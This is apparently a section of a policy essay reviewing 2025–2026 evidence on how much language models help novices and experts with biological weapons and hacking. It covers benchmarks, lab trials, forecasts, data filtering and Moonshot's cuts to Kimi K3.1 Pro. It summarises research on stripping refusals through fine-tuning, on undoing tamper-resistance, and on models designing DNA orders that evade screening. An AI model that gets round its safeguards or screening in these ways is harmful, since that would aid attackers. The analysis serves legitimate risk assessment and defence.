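Opinion began to change in early 2025, when models started to beat specialists on the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, built the test from questions that virologists wrote and checked. Each question describes a laboratory experiment, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements about it. An answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones.

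The questions are hard for people. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 36 virologists averaged 22.1 per cent. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the researchers behind a later laboratory trial recalls that OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of virologists on questions from their own specialties. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 55.8 per cent, or 63.1 per cent if its refusals are counted as correct answers.

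How far models surpass experts depends on the kind of question. OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Astra open-ended questions about published laboratory procedures that had been altered to contain a serious mistake. It scored 41 per cent, while the best fifth of a group of scientists with doctorates scored 54 per cent or more. Working out unaided what went wrong is harder than recognising a true statement in a list, and it is the task that someone alone in a laboratory more often faces.

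### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested whether beginners could use AI advice in a laboratory, which a test score cannot show. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 participants. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous answers switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

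Each participant worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks, which ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to producing a harmless virus. Together the tasks served as a proxy for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of the three central tasks as the main outcome. Four people with AI achieved this (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio between the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with the models making success much rarer or more than doubling its rate.

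The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. The trial is better evidence that eight weeks was too short for almost all the novices than that models don't help them, though it is often cited for the second claim.

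The secondary outcomes mostly favoured the group with AI. With AI, 68.8 per cent of people succeeded in keeping human cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3 per cent without it (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent (p = 0.025). The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it makes a very large effect on such tasks unlikely for models of that generation.

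When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. This matters because an attacker has no deadline. People who get further in eight weeks may be the ones who would finish in a year, although the trial did not follow anyone for that long.

Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most useful resource, and the AI group's opinion of the models fell as the weeks passed. Participants in the AI group who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

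The trial also left out much of what an attack would require. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine their separate tasks into one project. The results could therefore understate or overstate how much a model would help an attacker. A model may be good at finding suppliers, for example, or a novice may fail at the untested steps even with a model's help.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

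Some readers of the trial concluded that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire only through practice. If so, better models would help only a little. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) tested this explanation by examining the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. It looked at a task in which people had to choose genetic material and a method on a computer before assembling anything by hand.

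Much of the failure in the AI group happened while people were planning with the models, which often gave incorrect advice. The original count had seemed to point to poor practical skills, because 56 people requested the right materials and only 12 of them (21 per cent) finished the task. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and then used those. Only 29 used a combination of material and method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded.

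Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. If all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had received correct advice, and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who made the right choice despite poor advice were likely more capable than the rest. Nobody has published a repeat of the whole trial with 2026 models, so the larger effect remains a prediction.

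*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further, arguing that inexperience is a weak protection because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Active Site's results only partly support this. The designers had expected inexperience to make growing cells difficult, yet more than half of the people without AI learned to do it. But only five of 76 people completed the central sequence, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't need to buy materials or work in secret.

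### Larger gains at a computer

Models of the same generation helped much more with tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions from eight sets relevant to biosecurity, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

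Zhang and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied novices' odds of answering correctly by 4.16 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to about 17 per cent. Novices with AI still got most questions wrong, but they did better than experts without AI on three of the four question sets that had expert scores.

The models alone often did better than the novices using them, because the novices asked poor questions or overruled good answers they could not judge. An attacker who trusted the model would therefore have done better on these tasks than one who tried to check it. The novices' disadvantage should shrink as people learn to use models and as models do more of the work.

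*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, infers from the two trials that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. That is plausible, but comparing 4.16 with 1.42 does not measure the difference, because 4.16 is a ratio of odds on examination questions and 1.42 is a ratio of success rates on practical tasks. The computer trial was also less strict. Its ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned, and a few people noticed that some of the questions were available online.

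Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. Most of the models were closed, so the practical difference between closed and open models in mid-2025 was smaller than the theory suggests. Leading companies have since tightened their safeguards considerably.

### Trials run by the developers

Companies test their models on people before release, though few publish the results. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and listed such a trial for only Anthropic. The other six included DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI, which all published model weights.

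In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift from Claude as notable and say it contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic later tested how well biologists with doctorates could plan the reconstruction of a virus. It reported that those using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those using only the internet.

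Anthropic ran similar trials in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the company's safety document for the model, participants who used Mythos Preview wrote plans with an average of 4.3 critical failures. Earlier participants averaged 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. No one produced a complete procedure. In a second trial, on catastrophic scenarios, graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

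Opus 4.6 was associated with more failures than the older Opus model. It is unlikely to be worse at virology, so differences of this size may partly reflect chance or the particular people who took part. The improvement with Mythos Preview could be partly chance for the same reason. These are also written plans that nobody tried to carry out.

Later assessments rely more on expert judgement. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* concluded that OpenAI's model gave experts meaningful uplift on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, although the model's judgement was limited enough that people still had to guide it. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It treats the model as able to assist with known weapons but not as having crossed its threshold for new ones, and says the judgement about new weapons is much less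 clear than it was for earlier models.

Inventing a new threat still seems harder. OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to draw dangerous ideas out of a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes their verdict that the model struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel scenarios. The experts kept their prompts simple to imitate someone without specialist knowledge, so a specialist might get more from the model.

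### How open-weight models compare

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares the developer's open-weight model, Beam, with twelve other open-weight models on several biology tests. The table shows some of the report's results on the Virology Capabilities Test alongside those of closed models.

| Model | Weights | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | Text and images | 57.4% |
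| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | Text and images | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | Text and images | 48.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | Text only | 56.4% |
| Inkling 1T | Open | Text only | 55.5% |
| Beam | Open | Text only | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | Text only | 52.0% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | Text only | 50.5% |

Reflection used 107 questions without pictures from a revised version of the test, so the open and closed scores are not strictly comparable. But human experts averaged about the same on both versions, with 21.1 per cent on the text questions and 22.1 per cent on the full set, so the best open-weight models are probably close to the best closed ones in this kind of knowledge. On a related test about dangerous human pathogens, all thirteen open-weight models scored between 48 and 61 per cent, while the typical expert scored below 31 per cent on questions from their own field.

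OpenAI treats a score of 31 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test as one warning sign that a model might give novices meaningful help with known threats. GPT-6 Astra passed that threshold and two of OpenAI's three other thresholds, and OpenAI applies its strongest safeguards to the model as a precaution. All five open-weight models in the table also score above 31 per cent but lack those safeguards.

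Most of these models do not refuse reliably even before they are modified. Reflection tested them on 398 requests that a cautious model should decline. One model declined 77.1 per cent, Beam 64.6 per cent and another 61.3 per cent, but each of the remaining ten declined 35.9 per cent or fewer. Fine-tuning can reduce all these rates further.

Reflection also ran a small trial in which twenty participants with no scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Influenza experts helped design the marking scheme. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's total.

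The report concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial cannot support that conclusion, because no group worked without AI. Perhaps nobody would have scored above zero with only the internet, in which case the one score of 56 is alarming. Or the person who scored 56 may have been unusually capable and would have done well without AI. Because only one of ten people scored that high, the share of novices who could do so with Kimi K3 might be anywhere from 0.3 to 45 per cent (exact 95 per cent confidence interval). A group average is also a poor measure of this danger, because a single successful user would be enough to cause harm.

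Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3 because it was judging marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that of models already public. Beam did worse than Kimi K3, so its release added little risk by this baseline, which shifts as new models are released. That would be true however dangerous the public models already were.

### What experts expect

No trial measures the probability of a catastrophe, so estimates have to come from opinion. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the largest survey of this kind, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, for the probability that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

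The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3 per cent without further AI progress. It rose to 1.5 per cent if language models acquired several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median fell back to about 0.4 per cent with safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. If these yearly risks stayed constant, the chances over ten years would be about 3, 14 and 4 per cent respectively.

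Current models score more than twice as high as the average virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test. A good team would outscore its average member, but the survey's condition has probably been met or nearly met. If the experts were right, the world may already face the higher risk they described, unless the protections are working.

The reduction to 0.4 per cent depends on both safeguards and screening, but where users can strip a capable model's safeguards, only screening is left. Suppose that each protection divides the risk by the same factor. Together they divide it by 3.75 (1.5/0.4), so each divides it by about 1.9, and screening alone would leave a yearly risk of nearly 0.8 per cent, almost twice the risk with both. The real split could be very different, but the risk without safeguards would still be above 0.4 per cent if the experts assumed that safeguards reduce it by any amount.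 Safeguards on closed models still stop people who cannot run a large open model themselves.

The same institute later checked the accuracy of such forecasts. Before the results of Active Site's trial were known, experts and forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of participants would finish the central tasks without AI and 27 per cent with it. In the trial, 6.6 per cent finished without AI and 5.2 per cent with it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the generalist forecasters were more accurate than the specialists, and that most respondents slightly lowered their estimates of a large epidemic in 2028 after seeing the results. They also thought that the probability of an epidemic would be twice as high if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

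This record is a reason to doubt the 1.5 per cent figure. People who expected AI to more than double novices' success in a laboratory may also have overestimated how much it would help in an attack. But the notebooks suggest that they were partly just too early, because the models' worst errors have since disappeared. The respondents agreed more closely after discussing the trial and reading each other's forecasts, though sharing information can also lead people to make the same error.

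Ten years without such an epidemic would be only weak evidence that the yearly risk is 0.3 per cent rather than 1.5 per cent. The chance of ten such years is 97 per cent at the lower risk and 86 per cent at the higher.

### Scientists with bad intentions

The largest trials recruited novices because there are so many of them, but novices also have the most to learn. A model may make people with some training dangerous first, because they already know how to work in a laboratory and can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points to experts in neighbouring fields, who may need a model only to fill the gaps between their own subject and the one they want to misuse. None of the laboratory trials described here recruited such people.

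The few real cases fit this concern. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported weapons. Anthropic blocked them. Five cases are far too few to estimate a rate, and such research may have an innocent purpose. Anthropic can also see what its users ask, but if scientists were putting the same questions to a downloaded model, nobody could count them.

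Giving trained biologists a model and a laboratory would answer the question more directly, but it would be hard to do safely, because the more closely a trial resembles an attack, the more its participants learn about carrying one out. Researchers therefore use harmless substitutes or written plans, and both leave some doubt about whether the results would apply to a real attack.

### How far the biological defences have got

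Most of the biological defences Buterin relies on already exist, but few people benefit from them yet.

Existing ventilation and filter technology can make indoor air cleaner. In 2023 ASHRAE, the American society of heating and ventilation engineers, published a standard for the amount of clean air a building should supply during an outbreak. It is voluntary unless a building code adopts it. Owners pay for the equipment, but much of the benefit goes to people their visitors would otherwise have infected, so the equipment is unlikely to become widespread through the market alone.

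Ultraviolet light can disinfect air without increasing ventilation. Hospitals have long used lamps that shine above people's heads. A newer type, called far-UVC, can shine on an occupied room because its light hardly penetrates skin. Companies already sell these lamps, but they remain rare, and researchers are still studying their long-term safety and the ozone they produce. Controlling very contagious diseases would require installing lamps in most shared indoor spaces, and no government has yet undertaken a building programme on that scale.

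Early detection has gone further, though it protects people only if someone acts on the warning. The American government has run a national wastewater testing network since 2020 and also collects samples from arriving air travellers. Most wastewater tests look for specific known germs. Finding an engineered virus may require sequencing all the genetic material in a sample and looking for anything unusual, which SecureBio and a few other groups do at far fewer sites.

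Vaccines have become much faster to make. In 2020 regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund, wants to cut this to 100 days. But in August 2025 the American health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Developers can redesign mRNA vaccines more quickly than any other kind. A vaccine ready in 100 days would still need to reach billions of people.

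Screening DNA orders matters most for open-weight models, because it can stop an attacker whose model has no safeguards. A synthetic DNA supplier can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Many large suppliers do so voluntarily. A 2024 US policy required federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that screen, but it did not bind private buyers, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise it. In September 2026, Gounder still pointed to gaps in the screening rules.

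Models are also becoming able to defeat the screening. *Beam Model Technical Report* tested whether thirteen open-weight models could design orders that would pass local screening software and still be usable. Kimi K3 had the highest average score, at 46.2 per cent, and Beam scored 27.9 per cent. The researchers ordered no DNA, and an AI jury marked the results, so these scores do not show how often a real supplier would be deceived. They do suggest that removing a model's safeguards can also weaken screening, and that the two protections are therefore less independent than assumed in the calculation above. Suppliers can respond by testing their own software with the same models and fixing the gaps they find, but an attacker could still order from any supplier that does not screen.

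## Can a published model be made less useful to attackers?

Screening DNA orders stops an attacker at the supplier. Developers can also try to remove the danger from a model before publishing its weights. They can train it to refuse dangerous requests, train it to resist later modification, or keep dangerous material out of its training data.

Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights and changes only whether the model outputs it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) demonstrated this weakness by producing a version of gpt-oss, the company's own open-weight model, that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities.

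Training for tamper resistance tries to make dangerous knowledge hard to recover, for example by scrambling the model's internal processing of those topics while preserving everything else. Researchers measure how many steps of fine-tuning the protection withstands, each a small adjustment of the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo existing methods within several hundred steps or fewer. In the paper's own tests, this kind of protection faded quickly even when the further training used only harmless text.

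The developer of an open-weight model has to protect every version that anyone might make from it. Tse and colleagues list many kinds of modification and conclude that today's off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across the whole range. Claims that a safeguard works are also hard to compare, because researchers choose their own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common test. Its developers used it to try nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, some with special defences.

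Published weights may also endanger closed models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may be able to find weaknesses in closed models by studying a similar open-weight one, without being monitored by the closed models' developers.

### Keeping dangerous biology out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested whether leaving material out of a model's training data keeps the model from learning it. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on the full dataset, and for the others they removed documents about biology that an attacker might misuse.

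The researchers' strictest filter was a list of technical terms that a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. They discarded every training document containing at least two of these terms, which was 8 to 9 per cent of the total. They preferred removing too much to removing too little. In the last stage of training, a milder filter passed the flagged documents to a second program and kept those it classified as harmless, which roughly halved the number of documents removed in that stage. Running the second program took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

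To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. A model can score 46 per cent on it by always picking the longest of the four answers, while random guessing would score 25. So the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model cannot compare the answers. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

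The filtered models substantially resisted further training on the kind of text that had been removed. They did so for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the best earlier methods could withstand.

This is still a small attack in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more. They place more hope in the scarcity of good training material. The WMDP tests and documents cost over $200,000 to make, even though they are harmless substitutes. An attacker would need experts to assemble the dangerous equivalent, which is probably a serious obstacle for a lone individual but a minor one for a state.

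Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the same models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and found that the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one could disappear or even reverse. They ran each attack three times, for only 293 steps, so filtering may still help against longer attacks, but it does not guarantee tamper resistance.

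Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that users give it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding the scrambling method largely prevented this, so the two defences complement each other. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both supplied the information and trained the model further.

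How much this matters is open to dispute. The researchers point out that a person who can search for the right paper can also read it without a model. They also designed the questions to be trivial for a layperson with the abstract, so the test mainly measured reading. An attacker with a much stronger model could ask it to compare dozens of papers or explain why an experiment had failed, and a study of such small models can't show how much that would help.

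O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models on documents containing false biology, hoping the errors would block later learning. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and the documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers usually test the model they are about to publish, but a determined attacker would use a modified one. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI asked how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it in biology and hacking. Wallace and colleagues took the role of an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They also used OpenAI's own training methods, which few real attackers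 could match.

They compared the modified model with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High" capability. In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

On OpenAI's biology tests, the modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by very little. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about three to five points higher on average than DeepSeek's model. Most of the improvement came from removing the model's refusals and giving it web access, which fits O'Brien's finding that a model can use information it never learned.

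The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking ability. The modified model scored below o3, and none of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either field, and OpenAI published the weights.

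Wallace and colleagues did not modify the rival open-weight models in the same way, so comparing the scores probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the existing risk. But they warn that small additions could still add up to a dangerous level, and that even small open-weight models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace. The best open-weight models of 2026 exceed one of OpenAI's warning thresholds for virology even without modification, so the reassuring result of 2025 does not apply to them.

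Other developers have been slow to run such tests. When Stephen Casper and his co-authors surveyed the field in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), they knew of no frontier open-weight model except gpt-oss whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning tests before release. They worry that without common tests, developers will miss dangerous abilities or add safeguards that only look good in an evaluation. Tse and colleagues want auditors to have full access to the weights, because an auditor who can only send questions to a model cannot find out what it could do once modified.

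OpenAI's study also suggests that mild filtering achieves little. Before training gpt-oss, the company filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved the data from several other biology collections. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which has similar general abilities but whose biology data was not halved.

The results may differ from those of *Deep Ignorance* because the teams removed different amounts of data. A model will still learn a fact that appears in hundreds of documents if half of them are removed, but it may not if a filter removes almost every document on the subject. Model size may also matter, because gpt-oss is many times larger than O'Brien's models, and a more capable model may be able to work out more from the biology that remains. If so, developers will have to filter more strictly as models improve, and will lose more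 useful knowledge each time.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot reported removing training data to limit the hacking ability of one of the strongest open-weight models. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rising steadily during the later stages of training. The company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

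Moonshot then measured the effect on exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
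| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the new model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but they removed only about a sixth of the 57.2 points it would otherwise have gained over its predecessor.

An attacker can also try again. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, each attempt would succeed about 54 per cent of the time without the cuts and 43 per cent with them (1 − 0.095^(1/3) and 1 − 0.19^(1/3)). The attacker would then need four or five attempts with the published model to match three with the model without the cuts. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the attacker would still fail at some of them, however many attempts they made. Repeated attempts are easy on the attacker's own computer, but on a live system they may alert the defenders.

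The published model scored 47.7 points higher than Kimi K3, more than doubling its score, even though Moonshot had filtered out the security material. This is the strongest evidence that hacking is hard to separate from programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training added, across hundreds of kinds of task. The new model therefore probably kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security in its original training, and could make more use of it because it was better at programming in general. Some security material may also have slipped past the filter.

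OpenAI's failed attempt to improve gpt-oss at hacking supports the same conclusion. Most of the model's mistakes had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, used its tools poorly and abandoned promising approaches too soon. A developer who fixes those faults to build a better programming assistant also makes the model better at hacking, even if none of the training documents are about hacking.

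Nobody has shown what would happen if a developer kept security material out of a leading model's training data from the start. This would be closer to what *Deep Ignorance* did, and it might cut the score much further. But it would probably also make the model worse at writing secure code, since a programmer who has never read about a common mistake is more likely to make it.

TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights in early November. Moonshot says it aims to keep its open weights from pushing hacking ability beyond what already exists, and that the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. By its own figures, the cuts also moved the model from above DeepSeek's open-weight rival to below it. Under this rule, the amount of hacking ability that Moonshot may publish rises whenever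 a competitor releases something stronger. The delay it guarantees is short and similar to the existing lag. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

### Which skills can a developer leave out?

Removing hacking skill from a model would not help defenders who need the same skill. Attackers and defenders of software both begin by looking for flaws. Defenders can also benefit from writing exploits, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and helps them decide which repairs are urgent. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot itself defends open weights by arguing that they let more organisations check their own software, including old programs that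 get little attention. A model that is worse at finding flaws is less useful for those checks.

A cut that weakens both sides can help the attacker, as the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws shows. Suppose that Moonshot's scores were the shares of flaws that an attacker and a defender each find, although the company's test measured something else. The cuts would then lower both shares from 90.5 to 81 per cent. If users install every fix, the number of flaws the attacker can use rises from 8.6 to 15.4, because the defender misses twice as many. The cuts reduce that number only if users install fewer than about 58 per cent of the fixes. If they install half, it falls only from 49.5 to 48.2.

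If selective access limited the stronger model to defenders and left attackers with only the weaker one, the attacker's number would fall only slightly, from 8.6 to 7.7, with every fix installed. Attackers could also avoid this handicap by downloading DeepSeek's model instead.

Some later parts of an attack are easier to separate from defensive work, because few defenders need help disguising malicious software. China proposed export rules in October that make a similar distinction. AsiaOne reports that the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, but would only restrict tools that help find flaws. Leaving such malware material out of a model would have little effect on most defenders. It might not hinder attackers much either, since criminals can already buy malware, and a good general programmer can write much of it.

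Fraud is even harder to prevent this way, because an email that persuades people to trust a fake bank takes the same writing skill as an email from a real one. O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering training data works on a model's behaviour. They tested models whose developers had filtered out toxic text, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with crime can emerge without depending on any particular document.

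Specialist knowledge of pathogens is therefore the best candidate for removal. Most people who protect others from disease never need it. An engineer can install air filters and a hospital can plan for an epidemic without knowing which mutations help a virus spread.

Filtering mainly makes a model less useful to people who study viruses or develop vaccines. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their test of harmless biology knowledge because those subjects overlapped so much with the dangerous ones. A thoroughly filtered model would probably not help a virologist much. But there are few enough virologists for a developer to vet them, and they can give the model the papers they need or use a closed model.

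Laboratory skill is much harder to remove from a model. Beginners in the trial at Active Site struggled with growing cells and choosing the right genetic material, which are ordinary parts of medical research. Removing all help with such tasks would make the model far less useful to thousands of harmless laboratories. Filtering can remove information about what makes a pathogen dangerous, but someone could still use the model to learn how to work with cells.

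Models that people have already downloaded also limit what filtering can achieve. All thirteen open-weight models in Reflection's comparison outscored the typical expert on questions about dangerous human pathogens, so their developers either did not filter this material thoroughly or tried and failed. Anyone who wants those facts can keep using the older models. A filtered successor would reason better but know less about pathogens. Releasing it would be safer than releasing an unfiltered one to the extent that attackers could not get the missing knowledge from older models or published papers.

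## Hacking with open-weight models in 2026

Developers have not found a way to remove hacking skill from a model without also making it less useful to defenders, so the effects of releasing a capable model depend largely on how people use it. The first large test of this came in 2026. In April Anthropic announced a closed model that could break into software largely on its own. By the end of August anyone could download a model of similar ability, and in October a run of serious software flaws came to light. People on both sides of the argument over open-weight models had made predictions that others can now check.

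### What people expected in April

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) calls it the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing, because the company expected other models to reach the same ability before long. In its announcement, Anthropic warned that the consequences "could be severe" once the capability spread.

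Others put it more strongly. On 9 April Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly review of AI news, said that Mythos would give attackers "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits" for essentially all software, and that the result would be chaos. A day later Wiblin said on his podcast that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. Lambert (2026) later collected these statements in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* to compare them with what happened.

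Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and generally defends open models, had disagreed at the time. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he recalled that people had also predicted great danger from GPT-2 and GPT-4. He expected open models to reproduce a closed laboratory's capabilities 6 to 18 months later. He guessed that a model the size of Mythos would need about a hundred Nvidia H100 chips, at roughly $10,000 a day, so an open version would strengthen the best attackers without "handing a nuke to every teenager".

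He called these estimates rough. He did not know how much specialist knowledge had gone into Mythos, which would affect how soon others could copy it, or how much of the world's important software people could repair during months of private access. He also accepted that hacking might eventually make it "morally grey" to publish the strongest models.

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, thought AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took them to mean that nobody could keep these capabilities from attackers any longer. He agreed, and wanted governments to improve security instead of trying to control who has the models.

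Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and computer security, shared the alarm but drew a conclusion closer to d/acc. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he worried that attackers could use open-weight models to secretly find unknown flaws and to run long frauds with little human help. But Saxe (2026) argued in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that restricting models would make people less safe, because defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. He thought skilled attackers had less reason to change their methods, since they could already break into any organisation they wanted.

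### How far behind the open models were

In late 2026, estimates of the capability lag ranged from about two to seven months. They differ partly because they measure different abilities and partly because they use different start and end points for the lag.

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
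| Mozilla, September | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

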